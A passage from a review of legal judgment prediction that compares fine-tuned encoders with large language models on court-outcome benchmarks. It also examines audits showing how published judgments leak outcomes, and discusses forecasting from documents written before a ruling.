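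*Overview of CAIL2018* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition that used these data. After the teams had finalised their models, the organisers tested them on 35,922 newly collected judgments. The strongest entry reached a micro-F1 of 0.962 and a macro-F1 of 0.836 for charges, and 0.958 and 0.781 for law articles. The teams mostly used convolutional and recurrent networks, so it was possible to score this high without BERT.

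For prison terms, the best score was about 78 out of 100, but this is not the share of correct answers. If the court imposed t months and the model predicted t′, the error is

d = |ln(t + 1) − ln(t′ + 1)|

A prediction earns a full mark if d is at most 0.2. The score then drops by 0.2 for each further step of 0.2 in d, and is zero if d is above 1. For a ten-year (120-month) sentence, any prediction from 99 to 146 months earns a full mark. If the court imposed 12 months, a prediction of 24 months earns 0.4.

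Zhong and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the many factors that affect a sentence, such as the defendant's age and the amount of money involved. Teams greatly improved their scores by writing rules to extract such details from the text. Choosing from a list of sentence ranges also worked better than using simple linear regression to predict the number of months.

### Language models against smaller models

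The scores above from 2018 to 2021 are now mainly of historical interest. Early tests of general language models on legal classification were not encouraging. *ChatGPT may Pass the Bar Exam soon* (2023) tested ChatGPT on up to 1,000 cases from each LexGLUE dataset, and its full title describes the model as having "a Long Way to Go" on the benchmark. Shao et al. (2025), in *When Large Language Models Meet Law*, describe a study of Indian Supreme Court cases in which language models beat the baselines at naming statutes but did worse at predicting outcomes.

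More recent results go both ways. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, compared many systems on sentence length, the hardest of the Chinese tasks. They sampled 82,138 cases from CAIL2018, used 80% for training, and counted a prediction as correct only if it fell into the right one of ten ranges. They also tested the systems on CJO22, a separate set of 1,698 cases with much longer facts. The accuracies were:

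| | CAIL2018 | CJO22 |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts with a support vector machine | 42.1% | 33.2% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 42.3% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 11.4% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 38.1% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 41.8% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to search and reason | 46.2% | 44.3% |

On CAIL2018, BERT, which has 110 million parameters, and a word-count model both beat a prompted language model with 235 billion. However, the two smaller systems had been trained on about 65,000 labelled sentences, while the large model's prompt contained no labelled examples. On cases from a different collection, the smaller systems lost about nine points each and the large model lost less than one. A classifier trained on one dataset may therefore be a poor choice for another, even within the same country.

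The best system is a version of Qwen3-8B that Chen and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. While working on a case, the model can search statutes, sentencing guidelines, legal books and earlier judgments. Most of the reward depends on reaching the right sentence range, and a smaller part on how well the model lists the factors that affect the sentence, as graded by another language model.

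In one example, a man in Hunan province obtained 50,000 yuan by fraud, confessed, and compensated the victim. The trained model found the local guideline, under which 50,000 yuan is a "huge" amount with a starting range of three to ten years. It then reduced the sentence for the confession and the victim's forgiveness, reaching three years, the same sentence the court gave. An older system, which searched statutes and precedents but no local guidelines, suggested one to two years.

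Encoders have a clearer lead in *LLM-Assisted Causal Structure Disambiguation and Factor Extraction for Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026). On its CAIL test, a fine-tuned BERT scored 88.5, while Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B scored 68.0 and 66.6 without any training examples. A fine-tuned small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored 80.1. *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026) also reports that generative models generally do worse on prediction tasks, though the ones it compared date from 2023.

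*LegalReasoner* (2025) found the opposite on two other datasets, LegalHK and CMDL. The best BERT-based model got 65.3% and 59.2% of cases right, against 77.2% and 72.0% for OpenAI's o1. Qwen-2.5-72B reached 70.8% on LegalHK with prompting alone and 73.0% after fine-tuning. CMDL consists of Chinese cases with several defendants, which Xiao and colleagues removed from CAIL2018. Such cases require a model to keep track of who did what, which may favour large language models.

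The two approaches can also be combined. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) describes a system for a judgment prediction task with 803 Japanese test cases. Three of the five models that judge the individual claims are fine-tuned Japanese BERTs with 111 million parameters. The length limit still matters, since 41% of the training cases are too long for the part of BERT that predicts the overall verdict.

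These comparisons use language models from 2025 or earlier, so they may understate what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. They still support a practical rule that, with tens of thousands of labelled cases from the same court and a fixed list of outcomes, a fine-tuned encoder is a strong baseline that needs little compute. With few labels, or with cases from a different source, a large language model is more likely to perform better.

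Sometimes a model simpler than an encoder is enough. Lage-Freitas, Allende-Cid and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Brazilian Court Decisions*, trained ten kinds of model on 4,043 appeal decisions from the state of Alagoas, 60% of which denied the appeal. They took the inputs, case descriptions averaging 119 words, from the decisions themselves, assuming that lawyers' appeals read much the same. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, used only word frequencies and reached an F1 of 80.2 on whether an appeal succeeded at least in part, against 78.3 for a Portuguese BERT.

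The F1 scores in that study are hard to compare because BERT's appears to be a micro-F1, while XGBoost's is a macro-F1. BERT's F1 equals its accuracy to four decimal places in every outcome test, as a micro-F1 does when each case has one label. Accuracy is the safer comparison, and XGBoost's is higher, at 81.4% against BERT's 78.3%. When predicting whether an appeal was denied, partly granted or granted, Lage-Freitas and colleagues report BERT as the best model by F1, but its accuracy was 73.4% and XGBoost's was 77.0%.

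Language models can also write the court's order in full, which makes scoring harder. Kmainasi, Shahroor and Al-Ghraibah (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict the Outcome of Judicial Decisions?*, fine-tuned two Llama models on 3,752 Saudi commercial judgments to write the ruling from the facts and the court's reasons. They measured how closely the text resembled the real ruling and had another Llama model rate its quality. An order for the wrong sum or against the wrong party can share most of its words with the correct order, so a high similarity score does not mean that the model got the outcome right. The study did not compare the models with an encoder.

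### What a high score shows

A high score on the facts section shows that the model has found some correlation between the facts as the court wrote them and the outcome. Part of this correlation reflects the law, since injuries in police custody, for example, are strong evidence of a violation of Article 3. Another part may come from the judge's choice of what to record, such as the victim's forgiveness in the Hunan case. Later sections present direct evidence that facts sections leak the outcome, and tests in which scores fall on documents written before the decision.

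A reasonable defence of these benchmarks is that they test how well software understands legal text. Chalkidis and colleagues chose the LexGLUE datasets to check, "to a certain extent", whether systems can understand and reason about such text. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the text was available before the ruling. The text omits the verdict, and every model receives the same input and has to connect a long account of events with a legal category.

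This defence is stronger for comparing models than for measuring understanding. A model can rise in the ranking by reading the facts better or by picking up more of the judge's hints, and the score doesn't show which. Human results help by showing how much a careful reader can get from the same text. In the French custody study and on ILDC, lawyers did far better than the models. LexGLUE has no such comparison, which Chalkidis and colleagues list as a limitation, citing the high cost of having legal experts annotate the cases again.

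The ranking of models may also change with the input. LexGLUE's hierarchical models can process up to 8,192 tokens of a court's orderly account of the facts, and in the preliminary tests they did much better than a truncated BERT. They would lose that advantage on a two-page claim form, which is short and written before the other side has replied.

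## Audits of the words that classifiers rely on

A tribunal judge who writes that "the claimant failed to" prove something has usually decided that point against the claimant. A classifier trained on such accounts can learn to associate the phrase with the claimant losing without learning any employment law. The phrase is leakage because the judge could only have written it after the hearing. It is also a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the data but has no bearing on the legal question.

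Some shortcuts involve no leakage. For example, everyone knows from the start whether a worker has a lawyer, and this may well predict the result, but a tribunal can't dismiss a claim because the worker has no lawyer.

Giveaways also differ in how easy they are to spot. A search can find "failed to", but a list of suspicious phrases would not include the giveaway in the warehouse worker's case, which was that the manager kept no note of the conversation. An audit tries to measure how much of a classifier's score comes from giveaways.

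### Giveaway phrases in tribunal judgments

In July 2026, Watson and colleagues published an audit of their 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, using the 1,128 labelled by an expert as the test set. For each claim, the classifier received a short description, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts. GPT-4-turbo had written the summaries from the full judgments for *The CLC-UKET Dataset*, under instructions meant to keep the outcome out of them.

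The instructions did not always prevent leaks. Two law PhD students specialising in employment law read the text for each test claim, and 289 claims (25.6%) were marked as leaking the outcome by at least one of them. The guidelines' example of a leak was a summary stating that "the claim for unfair dismissal was struck out".

The students also predicted the outcome of every claim from the same text. Their macro-F1 was about 51 out of 100, compared with 62.3 for the best classifier, a linear model that counted three-word phrases. DeepSeek scored 47 without examples and 54 with five. The comparison disadvantages the students because the labels count withdrawn and settled claims as losses. A summary of the dispute may not show that the worker later withdrew, whereas a trained classifier can learn which kinds of claim tend to end that way. The guidelines also suggested that students spend only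 about a minute and a half on each claim.

Almost all the trained classifiers did substantially better on the leaking claims than on the others. The exception was a model that counted single words, probably because "dismissed" on its own can refer to the worker or to the claim.

To find the giveaways, the researchers had DeepSeek read the 5,000 phrases in the best model's vocabulary, without seeing their weights or the outcomes. It flagged 200 of them (4%) as plausibly disclosing the result, including "respondents failed to" and "sought to amend". The model gave some of its largest weights to flagged phrases, such as "claimant failed to" for a loss and "unauthorised deduction from" for a win. Watson and colleagues then changed what the model could see:

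| Phrases available to the model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All phrases, in training and testing | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.07 |
| All in training, flagged phrases masked in testing | 60.85 |
| Flagged phrases masked before training | 61.62 |

Always answering "lose" would score about 22 if the test claims have the same mix of outcomes as the whole dataset. The flagged phrases alone are therefore enough to beat the law students. But a model trained without those phrases did almost as well as the original. Watson and colleagues conclude that classifiers use phrases that give away the outcome when these are present but still find useful signal without them, so researchers can keep using published judgments if they audit the text.

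### Does useful signal survive?

A classifier can reach a score of about 62 without these 200 phrases. It is less clear whether what remains is information a lawyer could have had before the hearing, because that depends on how well the list captured the phrases that give away the outcome.

A law professor and a PhD candidate checked 30 phrases, ten from each of DeepSeek's three categories (explicit leakage, implicit leakage and none). They agreed on whether a phrase was leakage for 73% of the phrases. DeepSeek agreed with the PhD candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%. Since DeepSeek had flagged 20 of the 30 as leakage, a reviewer who called every phrase leakage would also have agreed with it on 67%.

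Some phrases on the list probably don't belong there. "Unauthorised deduction from" is part of the name of a claim for unpaid wages, which the worker writes on the claim form. Its large weight may mean that such claims often succeed. The score of 56.07 therefore partly measures the type of claim, which is legitimate information.

The list may also have missed many giveaways. The reviewers saw only ten of the 4,800 phrases that DeepSeek passed as clean. If one in ten of those 4,800 were a giveaway, the list would have missed 480, more than twice as many as it caught. The students were told to mark claims whose text "explicitly" revealed the outcome, so the unmarked claims may still contain subtler hints.

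The differences between the scores are also small for a test of this size. If macro-F1 changed by the same amount as accuracy, the drop from 62.27 to 60.85 would be a net change of 16 claims, and the drop to 61.62 a net change of seven. If exactly one of the original and masked models was right on 90 of the claims, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 1.6 points in either direction. Claims from the same judgment share their facts, which widens this margin further. So the experiment can't show whether masking before training lowers the score by a couple of points or not at all.

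GPT-4-turbo had read the whole judgment, including the verdict, when it chose which facts to keep in each summary, so its choice, like the judge's, may reflect the outcome. But these short summaries leave out most of the judge's wording, and a full facts section might reveal more about the outcome. Watson and colleagues ran the masking experiments only on the phrase-count model. A fine-tuned transformer reads words in context and could pick up hints that no three-word phrase captures.

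Masking can also mislead, because a model whose score holds up may have switched to another giveaway. In *Multi-Legal-Bench*, Ovcharov (2026) asked nine large language models to name the type of court or document in decisions from several European countries. These labels often appear in the text, and a simple keyword search identified the document type of 96% of the Dutch decisions. Hiding the label names lowered one model's accuracy on the Dutch decisions from 100% to 52%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 5's by only 0.1 points. Sonnet 5 presumably recognised the documents by other features. These tasks are much easier than predicting a verdict, but they show that the effect of masking depends on the model as well as the text.

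The same benchmark includes one outcome task, on French decisions, where the models were given the facts with the ruling removed. The keyword search did no better on this task than always giving the most common answer, which is right 32% of the time. Seven of the nine models scored between 30% and 41%.

### A human rights benchmark with the wrong labels

*Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports a score that recovered after masking because the model had another shortcut. The paper examines the 2019 human rights dataset, on which a hierarchical BERT had reached a macro-F1 of 82.0. Of the 3,549 training cases labelled "non-violation", 2,608 were inadmissible, meaning that the court rejected the application on formal grounds, such as lateness, without deciding whether the state had violated anything.

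In inadmissible cases, the facts section usually opens by naming the applicant and the lawyer. Other judgments give this information in a separate procedure section, which the dataset leaves out. As a result, the word "represented" appears in 68% of the non-violation cases and only 17% of the violation cases. The first paragraph number in the text also averages 1.8 for non-violations and 6.1 for violations, because the omitted procedure section contains the lowest-numbered paragraphs.

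Santosh and colleagues trained a hierarchical Legal-BERT on this data and got a macro-F1 of 81.2. When they deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases only, the score fell to 51.2, though some of the fall may come from the unfamiliar format. When they deleted the numbers before training as well, the score was 82.7.

This is the same pattern as in the tribunal study, on a much larger scale. But the retrained model still did not base its predictions on the law. When the researchers inserted "represented" into the facts of a violation case, the prediction flipped to non-violation. Chalkidis and colleagues had hidden names in the same dataset, but this did not reveal the much stronger shortcut in the layout.

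Santosh and colleagues propose a remedy that starts with training very small decision trees on single words. They collected the words the trees relied on, removed them from the vocabulary, trained new trees, and repeated the process. A human rights lawyer then sorted the collected words into legally relevant and distracting ones. The distracting words for this dataset included "represented", "national", "mr" and "lawyer". Sorting words takes much less of the lawyer's time than annotating whole cases.

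The next step was adversarial training. Extra classifiers try to recover the distracting features from the main model's internal representation of a case. The features are the country being sued, the length of the text and the listed words. The training adjusts the part of the model that reads the text to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(outcome) − Σ_k λ_k L(distractor k)

L is each classifier's error, and λ_k sets how much weight distractor k gets. Because of the minus sign, training favors a representation that predicts the outcome well but makes the extra classifiers fail. With all the measures in place, the macro-F1 was 81.5, about the same as before.

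The remaining score may still not reflect legal understanding, because the dataset counts inadmissible cases as non-violations. A model can score well by telling a rejected application from a full judgment, and text about a late or incomplete application probably differs in many ways that no word list covers. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, rechecked the labels and found that only 652 of the 3,549 training cases and 382 of the 1,024 test cases were true non-violations. Besides inadmissible cases, the errors included judgments that found a violation without using the expected keywords. The researchers built a new dataset without these errors, and Legal-BERT scored an F1 of 0.77 on a balanced sample of it.

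LexGLUE contains only admissible cases, so it does not have this problem. The score of 82.0 on the 2019 dataset is weak evidence of how well a model can tell violations from non-violations.

### Tone, authorship and invented facts

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes an audit of a large collection of US legal outcomes. The paper is about human preferences in creative work, and the legal cases appear only in an appendix because a ruling applies law to facts and does not express a preference. The audit is still one of the more useful ones because it reports what went wrong at each stage.

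Its first dataset had about 91,000 cases, and a fine-tuned language model reached an AUC of about 0.82 on it. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen win a higher score than a randomly chosen loss, so guessing scores 0.5. But the software that extracted the facts had also copied verdicts, awards and fees. Between 17% and 22% of the opinions in each group came after the outcome, such as rulings on who should pay the lawyers.

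Spangher and colleagues rebuilt the dataset and rewrote the extraction instructions over six rounds, until a separate language model that tried to name the winner from the facts alone found no genuine leaks. A simple word-frequency check then found leaks the model had missed, including settlement language and standard wording about sending cases back. Each case looked harmless on its own, and the pattern appeared only across many cases. The tribunal claims could contain similar undetected leaks, because the students also judged them one at a time.

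A later check found a leak created by the extraction. The researchers read 20 cases from each of three groups. In the largest group, the extraction model had invented the facts in five of the 20. The source documents were court forms in which both sides agreed to send the case back, and they contained no facts. Four of the five had a positive label, so the invented text was a clue to the outcome. Removing 2,639 such cases, 5% of the group, lowered the AUC of a word-based classifier from 0.740 to 0.719, but lowered the fine-tuned language model's AUC only from 0.784 to 0.782. Results from masking a phrase-count model may therefore not carry over to a transformer.

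The audit also measured how much the tone of the facts gives away. A classifier that used only the framing had AUCs of 0.63, 0.60 and 0.55 in the three groups, well below the full models. For two groups, Spangher and colleagues broke this down by the stage of the case:

| Stage | Who wrote the facts | AUC from framing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Judge, after deciding | 0.72 and 0.66 |
| Motion to dismiss | Plaintiff, in the complaint | 0.57 and 0.54 |

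This is fairly direct evidence that judges' accounts lean towards the result. It isn't conclusive, because cases that reach trial differ from those that end early, which may also explain the difference in tone. Still, the stronger signal in judge-written facts is what we would expect if judges arrange the facts to support their decision.

Most of the other shortcuts were facts about the parties or the period. In one group, 17.5% of the plaintiffs had no lawyer, and they won 3.9% of their cases, compared with 14% for the other plaintiffs. The researchers deleted the phrase that identified the plaintiffs without lawyers, but a classifier could still detect them from the facts with an AUC of 0.83, so the researchers dropped these cases.

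Time was less of a problem than might have been expected. Deleting years from the text changed the AUC by at most 0.004. Training on early cases and testing on later ones gave AUCs of 0.75, 0.72 and 0.70. The researchers attribute the one drop to a real fall in plaintiffs' success rate, from 22% to 10% since the 1980s.

Models can also learn shortcuts from documents written before the decision. For one US tribunal, the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.63 when Spangher and colleagues kept all of a petitioner's cases in either the training set or the test set. The model had partly been recognising petitioners from its training data.

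### Do models and experts point to the same facts?

Another kind of audit compares the passages that influence a model with those a lawyer considers important. Santosh and colleagues used integrated gradients for this. The method gradually changes the input from a blank text to the real one and adds up how much each token moves the prediction. Attention weights, which some earlier studies used as explanations, show only how a layer blends tokens.

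A lawyer who specialises in the European Court of Human Rights marked the paragraphs in each case that pointed to a violation. The researchers then took the same number of paragraphs, choosing those with the most influence on the model, and counted how many the lawyer had also marked. On the 2019 dataset, the ordinary model's overlap with the lawyer was 29.7%, compared with 28.2% for paragraphs picked at random. With all the measures against shortcuts applied, the overlap rose to 34.5%. When predicting violated articles in LexGLUE, it rose from 40.1% to 46.0%, compared with 36.7% for random choice. These scores have standard errors of about three points because they come from a few dozen cases, but the overlap rose on every task.

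Lawyers disagree about which words matter, so an overlap of 100% would not be a realistic target. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023), in *From Dissonance to Insights*, asked two human rights lawyers to highlight the words that mattered for each alleged violation in 40 cases. The average Cohen's kappa between them was only 0.24. It was 0.09 for allegations missing from the court's database, where the lawyers seem to have been less sure what the applicant was complaining about, and 0.28 for the others. Xu and colleagues also point out that the court's staff write the facts section and choose how to frame it, so the lawyers were working from the staff's selection of facts.

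The models agreed with the lawyers (kappas of 0.09 to 0.12) much less than the lawyers agreed with each other. Adding the text of the relevant article to the input raised the models' micro-F1 from about 66 to 74 but barely changed their agreement with the lawyers. A classifier can therefore become more accurate without relying more on the facts that lawyers consider decisive.

Namazov and colleagues used two more elaborate techniques to extract a model's reasons. The first searches for a small part of the text that is enough for the model to make the same prediction. The second tries several scoring methods and keeps the fragments whose removal changes the prediction most. A legal expert read only the extracted text from ten violation cases and judged whether it supported a violation and whether it was enough to conclude there had been one. The text did neither in seven of the ten cases for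 the first technique and nine for the second. Much of it consisted of unreadable fragments, such as "stated that, based" or parts of dates.

Ten cases is a small sample, and the extraction was partly at fault. On the researchers' measure of how well fragments preserve the model's prediction, those from the second technique scored 0.28, hardly better than the 0.25 for random fragments, so they may not show what the model used. The first technique scored 0.61, but most of its extracts still failed to convince the expert. Neither technique would be much help to a lawyer who wants to know why a classifier predicts defeat.

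A more practical test is to change a fact and check whether the model's prediction changes as it should. In *JPO* (2026), a study of criminal judgments, lawyers edited one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury. The study's own system changed its predicted article, charge or sentence in the direction the law requires in 83% of cases, compared with 61% for a model with ordinary fine-tuning and 43% for the pretrained model.

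Testing how a classifier responds when a fact changes requires people to agree on what the response should be, but not on which words matter. The test does not cover facts that should make no difference, so a model could respond correctly to a change in drug quantity and still change its answer when someone adds the word "represented".

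## Forecasting tests on documents written before the decision, and comparison with lawyers

Audits search a judgment for text that reveals its outcome. Testing on documents written before the decision largely avoids this leakage, because the author of a complaint or a lower court's ruling did not know the later decision. Such tests are rare. Medvedeva and McBride collected 171 English-language papers from 2014 to August 2023 that claim to predict court decisions, 78 of them on Chinese courts, and found only 12 that used suitable data. Three more might qualify, but their data are private, so others cannot check whether details such as the value of the claim came from the first filing or from the court.

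Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) repeat this count in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* and treat the problem as a case of the data leakage that affects hundreds of papers across the sciences. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) still name the use of information from the decision itself as the first gap in the research.

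The accuracies in the 12 papers ran from 56% to 79%. The highest came from a study of asylum decisions that drew on data such as the weather and news trends. Two studies of the US Supreme Court reached 70% with a database in which experts had coded 240 variables for each case, which few other courts have. Only seven of the 12 used text as input:

| Court or type of case | Text the model received | Reported result |
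|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights (2020 study) | Court's summary of a pending application | 75% accuracy |
| European Court of Human Rights (2021 study) | Court's summary of a pending application | 65% to 68% accuracy |
| German tax appeals | Lower court's decision | F1 of 0.57 |
| Brazilian federal small claims appeals | Lower court's decision | MCC of 0.37 |
| US class actions | Complaint | 67% accuracy |
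| Motions in US civil cases | Complaint | 61% accuracy |
| US civil cases | Legal briefs | MCC of 0.48 |

The studies used different measures and the courts have different base rates, so the results cannot be ranked. All are well below the scores above 90% that many papers on finished judgments report.

Good data are hard to get because many courts keep their records on paper, charge for them, or publish only some of their cases. Even where both lower and appeal courts publish, the losing side does not always appeal, so a model trained on appeals learns only from the cases that were appealed. Some developers use judgments instead. ADELE, an academic website for Italian and Bulgarian tax disputes, predicts outcomes from users' own descriptions of their claims, although its developers neither trained nor tested it on such descriptions.

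### The same human rights cases before and after judgment

The most direct evidence on how much the input matters comes from the European Court of Human Rights. The court "communicates" about 15% to 20% of applications to the government concerned, after they pass the first formal checks. It does so in a document that summarises the facts as the applicant describes them and puts questions to the government, for example whether cramped prison conditions amounted to degrading treatment. The court publishes this document, often years before the judgment.

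Medvedeva and colleagues linked these documents to the eventual decisions through the application numbers. This gave them two texts for each case: the communicated summary and the facts section of the final decision. They trained and tested the same models on the same cases, once with each text, always testing on a later year than the training data. The macro-F1 scores were:

| Test year | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
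|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cases | 640 | 976 | 1,386 | 1,806 | 2,264 |
| **Facts from the final decision** | | | | | |
| Word sequences with a support vector machine | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Hierarchical BERT | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Legal-BERT | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| **Communicated summary** | | | | | |
| Word sequences with a support vector machine | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
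| Hierarchical BERT | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Legal-BERT | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Medvedeva and McBride cite the hierarchical BERT's scores for 2019, which were 0.92 on the final facts and 0.64 on the summaries. The gap was widest that year. It was 0.16 to 0.18 from 2016 to 2018, and it disappeared in 2020.

The transformers clearly beat the word-sequence model on the final facts in four of the five years, but hardly ever did so on the summaries. BERT's advantage on the usual benchmarks was of little help in forecasting here.

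The forecasts should also be compared with the base rate, which is the accuracy of always answering "violation". In 2019 the support vector machine was right in 67% of cases, against a base rate of 58%. In 2020 the base rate was 67%, and all three models did worse, at 60% to 65%. The researchers had trained them on equal numbers of violations and non-violations, which makes sense for macro-F1 but doesn't match a court that finds a violation in two-thirds of cases.

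### How much of the gap is leakage?

The summary gives only the applicant's account, while the final facts also include the government's reply and whatever the court learned from it. That additional information is legitimate, and the rest of the difference is leakage. The distinction does not matter to an applicant who wants a forecast, since neither the reply nor the leaked part is available in time. It matters for research, because a model could receive the government's reply before the ruling but could never receive the leaked part.

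Medvedeva and colleagues tested one innocent explanation, that the final facts are slightly longer than the summaries (about 2,000 words against 1,800). They cut words from the middle of each text until it matched the length of the summary, and the support vector machine did about as well as before. They conclude that the ruling affects how the court words the facts. The experiment rules out length, but the shortened text still contained information from the government's side.

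The phrases the model relied on are more suggestive. Among its 100 most important features, those from the final facts averaged 2.5 words, compared with 1.4 for those from the summaries. Longer phrases are more likely to be stock wording, which a court may use differently depending on how the case ends.

The results for 2020 also point to leakage. If the models had scored well on earlier judgments because those texts included both sides' accounts, they should have done well in 2020 too, when the court still heard both sides. But the hierarchical BERT correctly classified 92% of non-violations and only 38% of violations. Medvedeva and colleagues checked the length, vocabulary and mix of countries, found nothing unusual, and call the year an anomaly.

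One possible cause is that the model relied on a shortcut that stopped working. Medvedeva and colleagues' non-violation cases include those that the court rejected as inadmissible on their merits, and the court writes those decisions in a different format from its judgments. In the related 2019 dataset, Santosh and colleagues had found that the word "represented" marked inadmissible cases and could flip a prediction. If judgments in 2020 began to mention the applicant's lawyer in the facts section, a model relying on that word would make this kind of error. Medvedeva and colleagues report that the format did not change, but searching the 2020 texts for "represented" would show whether this happened.

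An earlier study by Branting and others, described by Medvedeva and colleagues, also suggests that missing information matters. It used complaints about misconduct by US lawyers to predict whether the bar association would investigate or close the file. The best weighted F1 from the text of the complaint alone was 0.52. Adding other details about the complaint and the lawyer's history raised it to 0.55, and adding the codes that intake staff assigned to the allegations raised it to 0.70. Staff had already partly assessed the complaints when they assigned these codes, so not all of the gain came from new facts.

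These studies don't show how much of the 0.28 gap in 2019 comes from leakage, but the 2020 collapse suggests that a large share does. A direct test would give the models the communicated summary and the government's written reply, both written before the ruling. If the score stayed close to 0.64, most of the gap would have to come from the way the court writes up its facts.

Even the communicated summary makes forecasting easier. Court staff write it in a uniform style, and its questions to the government show which legal issues the court takes seriously. A person deciding whether to apply to the court has no such document.

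### Monthly forecasts and recent cases

*JURI SAYS* (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a website that published this kind of forecast every month. The system downloaded new documents from the court's database, trained a model on everything older than the latest month, and predicted that month's decisions from the communicated summaries. It showed each prediction and its probability beside the court's actual decision, and coloured the sentences that had influenced the prediction towards either outcome.

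The site reported 75% accuracy. Monthly retraining is closer to real use than a single test because the model always has the latest case law. The site still made its predictions after the court had ruled, although the input predated the rulings. The paper doesn't report how often the court found a violation in those months. If the rate was near the 67% in the 2021 study's test set for 2020, the site was about eight percentage points more accurate than a program that always answers "violation".

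Large language models raise a different problem, because they may have read about a past case during training. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, tested two models on past events, including US Supreme Court and federal appeals cases from 2014 to 2024. Telling the models in the prompt to reason only from what people knew before a given date did not fully work. Before the models were trained to avoid using later information, leakage rates ranged from 2% to 13% across three kinds of task. Zhang and Stadie expect leakage to be less of a problem for court cases than for share prices, because precedents and the procedural history already give a good basis for a forecast.

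A chronological split does not solve this problem, because the model's general training data may extend well past the date of the test cases. Medvedeva and McBride recommend the cleanest design, which is to collect documents for pending cases, record the predictions, and wait for the court to rule.

In early experiments, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) noticed that models remember well-known cases. To reduce this risk, *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* used 30 freedom-of-expression cases that the European Court of Human Rights published from April 2025 onwards. The model they used, GPT-5.4, has a knowledge cutoff of August 31, 2025, so roughly half of the cases could still have been in its training data.

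They call the task forecasting, but it is outcome categorisation, because the input was the facts section of the finished judgment and the relevant national law. GPT-5.4 also received a list of the precedents the court had cited in its reasoning. These inputs have more potential than most to leak the outcome.

Even so, the predictions were about as accurate as always answering "violation", which would have been right in 17 of the 22 cases with reported results. GPT-5.4 was right in 18 with a simple prompt and in 17 with either of two prompts that guided its reasoning. With so few cases, 17 correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 57% to 90%, so the test is weak evidence about the model's ability either way.

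One of the cases, *Tergek v Türkiye*, concerned printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. GPT-5.4 leaned towards finding that the authorities had acted without a legal basis, partly because a lower Turkish court had said so. The European court accepted that there was a legal basis because neither side disputed it. This was clear from the parties' submissions, which GPT-5.4 did not have. A facts section can therefore omit information that decides a point, even when it is written after the event.

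Raina and colleagues also had three law students rate the model's reasoning. The students rated it almost the same when the prediction was correct (4.27 out of 5) as when it was wrong (4.20), so a lawyer can't use a well-argued answer as a sign that the forecast is right.

### Predicting US cases from what the parties file

For *ClassActionPrediction*, Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues (2022) collected about 10,800 complaints, the documents that start lawsuits, from US class actions filed from 2012 to 2022. In a class action, one person sues on behalf of everyone with the same grievance. Most of the researchers worked at Darrow, a legal technology company. After reading hundreds of complaints from different courts, they wrote search patterns to extract the plaintiff's account of the facts and the allegations of what the defendant did wrong. They left out the background sections so that a model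 could not rely on details such as the size of the company.

The label was whether the plaintiff won or lost, but hardly any of these cases ended with a court deciding who was right:

| How the case ended | Label | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement | Win | 5,234 | 48.6% |
| Other result for the plaintiff | Win | 58 | 0.5% |
| Dismissal that nobody opposed | Lose | 4,544 | 42.2% |
| Dismissal at the defendant's request | Lose | 755 | 7.0% |
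| Other result for the defendant | Lose | 170 | 1.6% |

Almost 99% of the "wins" are settlements. A company may settle a weak claim because fighting it would cost more, and a strong claim may settle for very little. A private settlement may also appear in the court record only as an unopposed dismissal, and Lera and colleagues warn that their data count such cases as losses for the plaintiff. So a model trained on these labels learns to tell complaints that end in a recorded settlement from those that do not.

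The two labels are almost equally common, so guessing would be right about half the time. Longformer and Big Bird, two transformers with sparse attention, read the first 2,048 tokens of facts and allegations and were right in about 63% of cases. Given only the first 512 tokens of the allegations, BERT reached 65% and versions with legal pretraining about 66%. The best result, 66.8%, came from a BERT pretrained on US case law that received each allegation as a separate example. The cases were divided at random, not by date, so accuracy on newer complaints might well be lower.

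Legal pretraining improved results on these complaints by at most two points over ordinary BERT, compared with 7.6 points on a LexGLUE task made from US Supreme Court opinions. Semo and colleagues point out that the legal models had been pretrained on the benchmark's source texts but not on these complaints. This is another reason to doubt that a ranking of models on published opinions carries over to forecasting.

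They also asked legal experts from the company and final-year US law students to predict 200 of the cases from the same text, without looking anything up. The readers got 107 right (53.5%), one fewer than if they had always answered "win". Their MCC, calculated from the reported recall figures, is about 0.06. A Longformer trained on the other cases got 63% right, although it read only the first 2,048 tokens. If the readers and the model made their mistakes independently, a gap of that size on 200 cases would arise by chance about one time in 18, so the model's advantage is likely but not certain.

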